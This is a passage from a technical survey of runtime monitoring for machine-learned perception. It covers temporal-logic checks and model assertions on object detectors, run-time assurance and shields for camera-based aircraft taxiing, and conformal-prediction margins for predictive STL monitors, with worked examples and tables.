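The first G applies the rule to every frame. The second G covers all later frames, and the condition on frame − x limits these to the next two. Each must contain an object b with the same identifier and class as a.

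Here are three invented frames. The last column gives each box's left and right edges in pixels. The top and bottom edges do not move.

| Frame | Identifier | Class | Confidence | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | car | 0.92 | 400–520 |
| 0 | 2 | pedestrian | 0.85 | 100–140 |
| 0 | 3 | cyclist | 0.55 | 600–650 |
| 1 | 1 | car | 0.90 | 402–522 |
| 1 | 2 | pedestrian | 0.83 | 110–150 |
| 2 | 1 | car | 0.91 | 404–524 |
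| 2 | 2 | cyclist | 0.62 | 145–185 |

The monitor starts with the objects in frame 0:

- Object 1 has a confidence of 0.92 and is still a car in frames 1 and 2, so it meets the rule.
- Object 2 has a confidence of 0.85. It is still a pedestrian in frame 1 but a cyclist in frame 2, so it breaks the rule.
- Object 3 vanishes in frame 1. Its confidence was only 0.55, so the rule does not apply to it.

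In frame 1, object 2 again has a confidence above 0.8 and breaks the rule for the same reason. Frame 2 has no successors yet, so the monitor can't check its objects. The whole trace violates the rule, and an online monitor would report this as soon as it received frame 2. If object 3 had started with a confidence of 0.9, the monitor would have reported a violation one frame earlier.

In a second check, Balakrishnan and colleagues require an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its area, since objects move little between frames. The pedestrian's boxes in frames 0 and 1 share 30 of 40 pixels of width, or 75%. The boxes with identifier 2 in frames 1 and 2 share only 5 of 40 pixels, or 12.5%. The small overlap suggests that the detector may have classified both people correctly, and that the tracker moved identifier 2 from the pedestrian to a nearby cyclist.

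Such formulas are easy to get wrong. The formula that Balakrishnan and colleagues print for the overlap rule is weaker than their description of it. It requires the previous frame to contain *some* object b such that, *if* b has the same identifier as a, the two boxes overlap enough. Any object with a different identifier satisfies this condition. In the example, the car in frame 1 would make the formula true, and the monitor would miss the jump. Replacing "some object b" with "every object b" corrects the formula. For people with little experience of formal requirements, Hekmatnejad and colleagues recommend PyFoReL, a Python-like language.

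### Class changes in real recordings

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested a stricter rule on the six KITTI frames. The software must assign a class to a new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. The object with identifier 2 broke the rule because its class was cyclist in the first two frames, then pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian and cyclist.

The published coordinates suggest that these changes have different causes. At the first change, the box hardly moved or changed size (the old and new boxes had an intersection over union of 0.76), so the detector had probably given the same person a different class. At the second change to "pedestrian", the box with identifier 2 was only half as wide as before. It matched the previous box of object 3 much better than its own previous box, with an intersection over union of 0.82 compared with 0.43, so the identifier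 had moved to another person.

A violation thus proves that something went wrong, but not which program is at fault. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that some objects in these frames have inconsistent identifiers, although their method assumes that each object has a unique one. An engineer can avoid this assumption by looking for objects of the same class whose boxes intersect the original box. This complicates the formulas and works only if the camera takes frames quickly enough for the boxes to overlap.

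Practical rules also need exceptions, because a pedestrian who walks out of the picture or behind a van would otherwise cause a false alarm. Balakrishnan and colleagues exempt objects near the edge of the image. One STPL rule allows a confidently detected object to disappear away from the edges only if another object hides it. Another limits how far an object's confidence may fall within two seconds, unless the camera delivered fewer than 10 frames per second during the first of those seconds. The rule about classes can also be relaxed, for example to require the right class in only four out of five frames.

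Hekmatnejad and colleagues also applied the rule about hidden objects to the labels supplied with KITTI and found inconsistent uses of "largely occluded" in 17 of its 21 tracking recordings. In a recording of 390 images, the tool took less than two seconds to find three such frames. In each, a car labeled "largely occluded" had been labeled "partly occluded" one frame earlier. Finding these inconsistencies is useful because engineers treat such labels as ground truth when they train and test detectors.

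The logic can also express checks on laser scans. In a recording from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, a car ahead is missing from the annotations in one frame and present in the next. This breaks the rule that an approaching car must already have existed, further away, in the previous frame. The monitor detects the omission only when the car appears, so it can report the error but not prevent it.

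### The cost of monitoring

Checking an arbitrary STPL formula is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to be fast for all formulas. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a large group of formulas that a monitor can check much more quickly. In these formulas, no part that freezes a new frame refers back to an object or time frozen earlier. The rule about vanishing objects belongs to this group because it freezes only one frame.

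For this group, the time grows at most with

nᵏ · T²

multiplied by factors for the size of the formula and the spatial operations. Here n is the largest number of objects in a frame, k the number of object variables in use together, and T the number of frames. With five objects and three variables, the monitor has to consider 5³ = 125 combinations. With 20 objects, there are 8,000. The factor T² arises because the monitor may have to compare each frozen frame with every later one.

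Operations on boxes can add exponential overhead if a program stores each region as a plain list of rectangles, because repeated unions and intersections break the regions into more and more pieces. Dividing the image into cells of a fixed minimum size avoids this.

The STPL tool works offline, on complete recordings. PerceMon, the tool by Balakrishnan and colleagues, works online with a closely related logic and stores only the frames that a formula can refer to. They connected it to a driving simulator, in which a standard detector and tracker processed the camera images. One scene showed a cyclist crossing a badly lit road, and another a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly stepped out. The monitor checked two rules, the overlap rule and one that requires a confidently detected object to have existed in the previous frame. The average times per frame were:

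| Objects | Existence rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

At 25 frames per second, even the slowest check uses less than 2% of the 40 ms available for each frame. But checking time grows faster than the number of pairs: going from 5 to 10 objects increases the pairs fourfold, while the checks took 39 and 27 times as long. This growth could be a problem at a crowded crossing, which may contain many more than ten people. The experiment measured only speed, not how many detection errors the rules catch.

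### Checks written as ordinary code

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) uses Python functions, called model assertions, instead of temporal logic. Each assertion reads a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number. Zero means the assertion found nothing wrong, and a higher number means a more severe problem.

An engineer can write any function as a check, but a simple template covers many consistency checks. The engineer supplies an identifier for each output, a list of attributes that should stay the same, and a time T, and the program generates the checks. For example, within T seconds an object may appear or disappear, but it may not appear, disappear and appear again.

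Kang and colleagues tried six assertions on four workloads: television news, video from a street camera, sensor data from self-driving cars, and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They drew 50 flagged cases at random for each assertion and checked by hand whether the model had made an error:

| Assertion | Workload | Raises an alarm when | Share with a model error |
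|---|---|---|---|
| news | television news | a face in one scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |
| flicker | street video | a vehicle disappears and soon reappears | 96% |
| appear | street video | a vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| multibox | street video, self-driving cars | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| agree | self-driving cars | the laser and camera detections do not match | 98% |
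| ECG | heart rhythm | the classification changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |

The multibox check relies on physics rather than consistency over time, since three cars cannot occupy nearly the same place. The ECG check uses medical guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, including shared functions such as the one that computes the overlap of two boxes.

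This precision is much higher than that of most activation monitors tested on unknown classes, whose alarms were correct between about half and four-fifths of the time. One reason is that these assertions describe situations that are impossible or very unlikely, whereas an activation monitor only detects unfamiliar ones. The test conditions also helped, because the television researchers had supplied 50 hours of video they knew to be problematic, and the street detector had been trained on still photographs and made many errors. Even with a perfect score on 50 cases, the true share of false alarms could be as high as about 6%.

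In 2 of the 50 flicker cases and 6 of the 50 appear cases, the detector was right and the program had matched the wrong vehicles, as it did in the KITTI frames. These cases account for all the remaining false alarms, so both assertions reach 100% precision if errors in assigning identifiers also count as errors.

Precision does not measure how many errors the assertions miss. But Kang and colleagues show that the assertions find errors that a confidence threshold would not. Some of the wrong boxes in the street video had higher confidence than about 94% of all boxes, so a monitor that rejects only uncertain outputs would have accepted them.

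Checks on an object detector's output can be written as Python functions or as formulas in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). A Python function can express any check a programmer can think of, and most engineers can read it. An STPL formula has an exact meaning that does not depend on a particular program, so a car manufacturer can use it as a requirement for its suppliers. The amount of computation needed to check the formula is also known in advance.

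### Retraining on flagged data

A consistency check can often suggest a correction. If a car is present in frames 1 and 3 but missing in frame 2, a program can insert a box halfway between its neighbours. If an object's class changes, the program can replace the odd one out with the most common class. Kang and colleagues used such corrections as training labels, without any help from people:

| Workload | Before retraining | After retraining |
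|---|---|---|
| Street video (mean average precision) | 34.4 | 49.9 |
| Self-driving cars (mean average precision) | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Heart rhythm (accuracy, %) | 70.7 | 72.1 |

Kang and colleagues retrained the street detector on 1,000 frames, 750 flagged by the flicker check and 250 chosen at random. Its mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed objects and wrong detections, rose by 45% of its old value. (The paper reports 46.4%, which does not quite match its table.) The training and test videos were recorded on different days but showed the same street, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

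For self-driving cars, the program projected the laser detector's boxes into the camera image and used them as corrected labels for the camera detector. The heart-rhythm classifier gained only 1.4 percentage points.

The assertions can also help people choose which data to label by hand. In the first round, the method draws examples evenly from those flagged by the different assertions. After retraining, it measures how much each assertion's alarms have fallen and takes more examples from the assertions with the largest drops. For a quarter of each round, it chooses among the assertions at random so that none is left out. If no assertion's alarms fall by at least 1%, it reverts to a conventional selection method.

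On the street video, this method reached a score of 62 with 40% fewer labels than choosing images at random or choosing the ones the detector was least certain about. After five rounds, it scored 1.5 points higher than both. On the heart-rhythm data, where only one assertion was available, it generally did as well as choosing uncertain examples.

### Errors that stay the same

Consistency can prove that a detector has made errors, but never that it has made none. Suppose a detector classifies the same person in ten frames, seven times as a cyclist and three times as a pedestrian. If the person's true class did not change, at least three outputs are wrong. In general, the smallest possible number of errors is

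number of frames − number of frames with the most common class

The true number of wrong outputs may be much higher. If the person is a pedestrian, seven are wrong, and if the object is a parked scooter, all ten are. When the detector outputs "cyclist" ten times, the minimum inferred from its outputs is zero, whatever the object is.

In the Tempe data, the classification remained "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. For most of that time, the software expected the woman to travel along the neighbouring lane when she was crossing it. A rule about stable classes would not have detected any error in this period.

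A detector can also miss objects consistently. A rule about every detected object holds in any frame with no detections, so a detector that never detects anything satisfies both PerceMon rules and raises no flicker or multibox alarm. Gaps in the training data can cause lasting errors. Kang and colleagues give the example of training data without snow-covered cars. A detector trained on it might miss the same white car in every frame.

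Comparing two sensors can catch such an error if only one of them makes it. The example code by Kang and colleagues raises an alarm when the laser detector reports a car and the camera detector does not. It would not react to a car that only the camera detects.

Automatic corrections can spread a consistent error. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist in four frames and correctly in the fifth, applying the most common label to all five changes the one correct label. Retraining then teaches the detector the wrong label. The gains on the street video suggest that this happened less often than useful corrections, but the average score does not show which kinds of object the detector became worse at identifying.

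A correct output can also break a consistency rule. A cyclist who gets off and walks becomes a pedestrian. A child who runs out from behind a van appears in the middle of the image with no earlier detection, which would violate PerceMon's existence rule just when the car most needs to react. The system should therefore not ignore a new detection because it triggered a consistency alarm. It is safer to treat the object as an obstacle until its class and position are clear.

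### Rules without a list of objects

STPL and the model assertions for video rely on a detector's list of objects, and most of their rules also need a tracker. The recent paper *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* tries to reduce this dependence by evaluating its rules directly on embeddings. It criticises the additional learned modules that turn images into logical statements as often slow and brittle. It uses conformal calibration, a statistical method based on held-out examples, to set the threshold at which an embedding counts as matching a statement. In several robot manipulation environments, its verdicts agreed closely with ground truth, including for rules about sequences of actions.

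Two of the researchers behind STPL have moved in a similar direction. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained to estimate safety-relevant quantities from images, with a statistical guarantee for its verdicts. Other researchers have kept explicit spatial rules but changed how a monitor evaluates them. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025), for example, uses automata, which are state machines like the one for the Java iterator.

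Embeddings avoid errors in matching identifiers, but two situations that a rule must distinguish can have almost the same embedding. Calibration on held-out examples can reveal this problem only if the examples include such cases with correct labels, so some ground truth is still necessary before deployment.

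## An aircraft taxiing by camera, monitored through its position

A detector that makes the same mistake in every frame never breaks a consistency rule. If its output steers a vehicle, however, the mistake can show up in where the vehicle goes. An engineer can then ignore the network and monitor the position of the whole system. For an aircraft that taxis along a centreline, the rule might be

G (|cte| ≤ 8)

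where cte, the cross-track error, is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres.

Much of the research on this task uses TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error and the heading error (he), the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. The limit on cross-track error varies between studies. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement as 1.5 m. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* uses 8 m, the edge of the taxiway.

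The monitor needs its own measurement of the aircraft's position. In that version of TaxiNet, the network's outputs always lie within the safe range, so a monitor that applied the rule to them would never report a violation, even if the aircraft were on the grass.

### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

Run-time assurance adds a second, simpler controller that engineers trust. The network steers until the monitor raises an alarm, and then a switch hands control to the simpler controller. Seto and colleagues proposed this design for control systems in 1998 and called it the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the design's history and describes a draft revision of the industry standard that applies it to aircraft.

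The switching rule needs a threshold well inside the safety limit, because the fallback takes time to work. It also needs a condition for returning control to the network. If the two conditions are too close together, the system may switch back and forth rapidly.

The design appeals to aircraft makers because of how authorities certify software. Engineers normally have to trace code to a requirement, which is impossible for a network's weights. With run-time assurance, they certify the monitor, switch and fallback to the level the network's task would require. One aim of the standard is to let them upgrade the network later with as little recertification as possible.

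In return, the draft standard requires that, in every situation where the network may operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can take over and keep the system safe. Where either is missing, engineers must add it or forbid the network to operate.

### When the switch has to happen

Suppose the fallback simply brakes in a straight line. Before the aircraft stops, it travels a distance v·t during the delay t between the alarm and the start of braking, and then v²/2a while it brakes with deceleration a. If it points away from the centreline by the angle he, the switch must happen no later than the moment when

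|cte| + sin(he) · (v·t + v²/2a) = 8

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a taxi speed of 5 m/s for a small Cessna and the same sine rule for sideways movement. With an assumed delay of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the aircraft travels 10 m during the delay and 12.5 m while braking, or 22.5 m in total. At a heading error of 10°, 3.9 m of that is sideways, so the switch must happen at an offset of 4.1 m. If the position measurement can be wrong by 1 m, the threshold drops to 3.1 m.

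| Speed | Heading error | Distance to stop | Sideways movement | Latest offset for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 10° | 8.1 m | 1.4 m | 6.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 10° | 22.5 m | 3.9 m | 4.1 m |
| 5 m/s | 20° | 22.5 m | 7.7 m | 0.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 30° | 22.5 m | 11.3 m | none |
| 12.9 m/s | 10° | 108.4 m | 18.8 m | none |

The speed in the last row is 25 knots, which *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) assumes for taxiing on a wet runway at dusk. At that speed, an aircraft on the centreline but pointing 10° away from it can't stop within 8 m of the line. At 5 m/s, no offset is safe once the heading error exceeds about 21°. The monitor must therefore limit speed and heading as well as position.

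The table also assumes that the aircraft keeps its heading during the delay, but a faulty network may be turning it further away. The Cessna's front and rear wheels are 5 m apart. If the front wheel points 5° outwards during the 2 seconds, the heading error grows from 10° to 20° and the sideways movement from 3.9 m to 6.9 m, so the switch would have to happen at 1.1 m.

### Three position estimates and a badly trained network

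Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration of this design at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker. Three conventional programs estimate the cross-track error without the neural network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the velocities that the satellite receiver measures. The system prefers this estimate.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline in the camera image with classical edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to reset the GPS estimate.
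- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it when the other two are unavailable.

The resets matter because sums accumulate errors. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s produces a position error of 3 m after a minute. When accelerations are summed, the position error grows with the square of time, so a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 4.5 m after 30 seconds.

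A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and another program then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT according to the current offset and the offset at which the aircraft would stop. SLOW avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway because it shortens the stopping distance, as the first two rows of the table illustrate, and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and helps decide when to return to normal operation. The team generated the selector and the command logic from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness that does not cover the accuracy of the sensors.

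To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer shows individual runs but does not report failure rates or count unnecessary stops. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) also presents the work as a demonstration.

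Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. A related question is why the aircraft needs a network if GPS already measures its position. One answer is that the monitor can tolerate larger position errors than centreline tracking can. An estimate that is wrong by up to 2 m is too inaccurate to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, but a monitor can still use it to keep the aircraft within 8 m. The architecture makes most sense where the safety limit is this much looser than the performance target.

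### Learning which conditions are safe

A monitor can also predict from the surroundings whether the aircraft will stay near the centreline. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, to learn such a monitor for TaxiNet. Like the runway detector's monitor, it checks operating conditions, but its limits come from simulated failures of the whole system instead of engineering judgement.

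They first described the possible situations in a short program: any time from 6 am to 6 pm, rain in a third of cases, and a starting position up to 8 m from the centreline with the nose up to 30° off. They then ran 500 simulations in the flight simulator X-Plane with the requirement

F[0,10] G (|cte| < 2.5)

The aircraft must come within 2.5 m of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. In simulation the true position is known, so a program can label every moment. Each label describes the future, which makes the monitor predictive. A moment counts as safe if the requirement holds in at least 8 of the 10 time steps that follow a gap of 5 steps, which gives the fallback time to act.

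A learning algorithm then built a decision tree, a series of simple questions that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm". Torfah and colleagues weighted missed dangers more heavily than false alarms. They recommend that the monitor not use the camera image or the network's output, because neither is reliable when the network is failing.

The first tree used only the time, the weather and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly in clear weather between noon and 6 pm, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway and caused the network to make errors. On very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow, it raised far fewer. But the aircraft still often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along, where black skid marks covered the centreline. A second tree that also received data on skid marks raised an alarm after ten time steps on such a stretch. The fallback steered the aircraft back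 to the middle, and the network resumed control after the skid marks ended.

Only another observation could solve the problem, as with the child behind the parked van. Retraining is an alternative when engineers know the cause, and in the earlier VerifAI study it removed the effect of shadows. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the monitors with example runs but don't report how many failures the monitors missed. Their fallback was a mock controller imitating human control, and it may be more dependable than a real person taking over at short notice.

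### Temporal rules and a second network

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu of NASA and Boeing, combines a statistical analysis tool with a temporal-logic monitor. Before deployment, the tool runs simulations to find the conditions in which the taxiing system fails. When the aircraft had to stay within 30 feet (9.1 m) of the centreline, almost no runs succeeded. About half succeeded with a limit of 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. The success rate also depended on the time of day, and was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm.

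The monitor's thresholds are based on such results. One rule is meant to raise an alarm if a heading error above 10° lasts for more than 10 seconds, although the formula as printed is also violated by any heading error between 8° and 10°. At 5 m/s, the top speed in another rule, an aircraft pointing 10° away from the centreline moves 8.7 m sideways in 10 seconds. With the delay and braking assumed in the worked example, it would stop 12.6 m from the centreline, just beyond the 40-foot (12.2 m) limit. The heading rule is therefore too slow to be the final safeguard, but a rule about position could react sooner.

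He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, extend the set to 28 rules. The sources of the signals matter as much as the rules:

| Rule | Source of the signal |
|---|---|
| An aircraft near the right edge must not point right for long | the network's output |
| The estimates must not jump, or stay unchanged for long | the network's output |
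| The aircraft must not swing from side to side | the network's output |
| The aircraft must keep a minimum speed along the runway | navigation system |
| The system operates only from 9 am to 2.30 pm | clock |
| The system must not switch between components too often | the monitor's own record |

The first rule is the closest to the real safety property, but it uses the network's estimates of position and heading, so it can't detect drift that those estimates don't show. He and Schumann include a navigation system such as GPS but do not treat its measurements as verified. The time limit is also doubtful, since they found that performance drops after 2 pm.

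Their main addition is a second neural network. The first performs well overall but has a small bias on one side of the centreline, where the second is better. Dirt on the lens makes the first network fail when it appears in certain parts of the image. The second is less accurate in general but less sensitive to dirt. When the monitor detects dirt in one of those places, the system switches to the second network, and it uses the trusted fallback only if neither network meets the requirements. Both papers analyse failures in simulation, but neither reports how often an aircraft with the complete monitor leaves the runway.

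### Deriving the monitor from the controller

Engineers can also calculate which network outputs would endanger the aircraft. *Assumption Generation* does this with a simplified model. It divides the taxiway into left, centre and right, and the heading into left, straight and right. The controller reacts to the nine possible estimates as follows:

| Estimated position | Nose left | Nose straight | Nose right |
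|---|---|---|---|
| Left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The method starts with no restriction on the network, so any estimate can follow any other. It then works backwards from the unsafe states, where the aircraft is off the taxiway or has turned by more than 35°, and removes every estimate that would lead there. The result is the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of estimates certain to keep the aircraft safe.

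Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway with its nose pointing right. Only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway. The requirement therefore allows the network to output the correct "right, nose right", but also "centre, nose right" or "right, nose straight", because the controller turns left in all three cases. A comparison with the ground truth would flag the last two as errors, although they do no harm.

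This form of the requirement refers to the true position, which the aircraft may be unable to measure. The method can also produce a monitor that reads only the estimates. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre with its nose straight:

1. The network wrongly outputs "left, nose straight". The controller turns right, which brings the aircraft to the right side with its nose to the right.
2. The network outputs "centre, nose straight". The controller would go straight and leave the taxiway, so the monitor raises an alarm.

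The two estimates look plausible together, as if a right turn had brought the aircraft back to the centre. The monitor can still detect the danger because it has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach in the model. In effect, it uses dead reckoning, working out where the aircraft must be from the starting point and the commands since then.

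The monitor is small compared with the combined model of controller and aircraft, which has 99 states. With 101 positions instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation took about 82 seconds. A model checker confirmed that, in the model, the aircraft never violates either of the two safety limits when the monitor is used. However, the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the run became longer, whether the network was more or less accurate. The aircraft therefore still needs a fallback. The guarantee also holds only if the real aircraft moves as the model does.

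By contrast, the guards that Păsăreanu and colleagues derive from region contracts can reject an image before the network produces a dangerous estimate. The contracts can also include a limit on the network's estimated uncertainty. But these guards require proofs about the network itself, which the weakest assumption avoids by treating the network as a black box.

### Shields that block single actions

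In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A shield applies the same safety check to each action before the program carries it out. It removes the unsafe actions and lets the program choose among the rest, whereas the Simplex architecture hands over control.

In the simplified taxiway model, when an aircraft is on the right side of the taxiway and pointing straight ahead, the shield lets it turn left or go straight but not turn right. If the aircraft is also pointing right, the shield allows only a left turn. The shield needs the aircraft's position and heading, and a neural network that estimates them from camera images can be wrong.

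*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) addresses this problem by having the perception component supply a set of possible states instead of one. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. The experiment is another simulated taxiing task, in which a convolutional network estimates cross-track error and heading error from colour images. Cross-track error is divided into five ranges and heading error into three.

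In the three-by-three model, uncertainty about the aircraft's state limits which actions the shield can allow. If the aircraft is on the right and its nose is either straight or to the right, only a left turn is safe in both cases. If it may be on the right with its nose to the right or on the left with its nose to the left, the first state requires a left turn and the second a right turn. No steering action is safe in both, so the shield needs a fallback such as braking.

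### Shared failures and unsafe fallbacks

Several monitors help only if they don't fail together. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* lists hidden or obscured centreline markings as one cause of an aircraft leaving the runway. Skid marks could mislead both the neural network and Cofer's vision monitor, since both use the camera to find the same line. If GPS were also unavailable, only the inertial estimate would be independent of the markings, and its error grows quickly.

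The fallback needs the same scrutiny. He et al. list dead reckoning, stopping and contacting a remote operator as options. A stopped aircraft will not run off the edge, but it may block a runway that another aircraft needs. A remote operator needs enough warning to respond, and an aircraft already 5 m from the centreline, taxiing at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10°, crosses the 8 m limit in about 3.5 seconds. The operator also has to be paying attention, and in the Tempe crash the human operator who served as the fallback was looking at a phone.

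### When the camera is the only sensor

Without GPS or inertial sensors, a monitor can still check that the estimates fit the laws of motion. The cross-track error should change at a rate of v·sin(he), so an estimated offset that grows by 1 m per second at 5 m/s contradicts an estimated heading error of zero. This check catches sudden errors but not a constant one. Suppose the network always estimates the aircraft's position as 9 m too far left. The controller steers right until the estimated offset is zero, which leaves the aircraft 9 m right of the centreline and off the taxiway, even though the estimates may have fit the laws of motion throughout.

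Dead reckoning could detect this error, because the commands alone imply that the aircraft has moved 9 m to the right. But it needs a known starting point and accurate steering. A constant heading error of 0.5° that the model doesn't include adds up to 4.4 m over 500 m of taxiing, more than half the distance to the edge. To correct that, the aircraft needs a new position measurement, and only the camera provides one.

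Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the uncertainty that a network predicts for its own position estimates. This can identify images with high predicted uncertainty, but it would miss a wrong estimate with low predicted uncertainty. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead models the aircraft, camera and network together as a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with a fixed probability. Such a model can help engineers decide before deployment whether the risk is acceptable, but its probabilities come from earlier images and may not hold for the aircraft's current runway.

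## Predictive monitors with a stated probability of error

A predictive monitor uses a learned model to forecast the next few seconds and checks the forecast against a signal temporal logic (STL) rule. This gives a taxiing aircraft's fallback more time to work.

A predictive monitor's forecast may be wrong, so an engineer needs to know how often to expect a wrong verdict. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that guarantees for learned components should be statistical, because failures are so easy to find that a perfect component seems unlikely. Conformal prediction is a common way to get such a guarantee. It uses the errors of past forecasts to set a safety margin for the next one.

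### From forecast errors to a margin

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply conformal prediction to the robustness value, the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a rule. Suppose the rule is that an aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline for the next five seconds:

G[0,5] (|cte| ≤ 8)

Its robustness value is 8 minus the largest offset in those five seconds. The method has four steps:

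1. Train a predictor on some of the recorded runs. It forecasts the next offsets from the offsets so far.
2. Take other runs, which the predictor did not see in training, as the calibration set. Stop each one at the same moment, forecast the rest, and compute the score, which is the predicted robustness value minus the actual one. A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For k calibration runs and an error level δ, the margin C is the score in position p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
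4. In operation, subtract C from the predicted robustness value of the current run. If the result is positive, report that the aircraft will obey the rule.

With 99 calibration runs and an error level of 5%, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest score. Here are some invented scores:

| Position | 1 | 50 | 94 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (m) | −1.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

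The margin is 1.8 m. If the largest offset in the forecast is 5.0 m, the predicted robustness value is 3.0 m and the lower bound is 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2 m, so the monitor certifies the run. If the largest offset is 6.8 m, the predicted robustness value is 1.2 m and the lower bound is 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6 m, so the monitor can't certify the run and the verdict is undecided. This does not mean that a violation is likely, since the forecast itself stays within the limit.

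Once the current run is over, its score can fall in any of 100 positions relative to the 99 calibration scores. If the run is of the same kind as the calibration runs, each position is equally likely. Its score exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it falls in one of the top five positions, which has a probability of 5%. This is why the 95th score is the right one. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, the rank p is larger than the number of runs k, and there is no finite margin at this error level.

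Statisticians call the condition in this argument exchangeability. It means that shuffling the order of the runs, including the new one, would not change the probability of any sequence of scores. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. Calibration runs on dry days and a new run in the rain are not. If the condition holds, then

P(actual robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C) ≥ 1 − δ

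The guarantee holds regardless of how accurate the predictor is. A poor predictor makes large errors, which widen the margin, so the monitor certifies few runs.

### An aircraft and a car in simulation

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. They set the error level at 5% and used LSTMs, which are neural networks that process a sequence one step at a time. At 2.3 seconds into the manoeuvre, the monitor had to predict whether the altitude would stay above 750 m for the next two seconds.

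The car drove through a long left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator, under one of two neural-network controllers. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, a learned function meant to keep the car in a safe region. The lane rule limits the cross-track error to 2.25 after the first ten seconds. The recovery rule requires a car that drifts beyond 1.25 to return within five seconds and then stay inside that limit for five more. Each row of the table covers 100 test runs:

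| System and rule | Calibration runs | Robustness above the lower bound | No wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 5,680 | 96 | 100 |
| Car (imitation), lane | 200 | 95 | 99 |
| Car (barrier function), lane | 200 | 95 | 100 |
| Car (imitation), recovery | 200 | 98 | 99 |
| Car (barrier function), recovery | 200 | 92 | 98 |

The third column tests the guarantee of 95 on average. The 92 in the last row is not evidence against it, because a count of 92 or lower would occur in about one test in eight even if the true rate were exactly 95%. The last column includes runs that the monitor did not certify, so a monitor that never certified anything would score 100.

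Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which puts a margin around the forecast at every time step and then computes the worst robustness value within those margins. This method can identify which part of a rule is at risk and when, but it has to divide the 5% among all the steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, that leaves 0.025% per step and requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the margin at each step is the largest error observed there, so a single unusual run can set it. They did not try this method on the car, because CARLA runs in real time and data collection was slow.

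### What the 5% averages over

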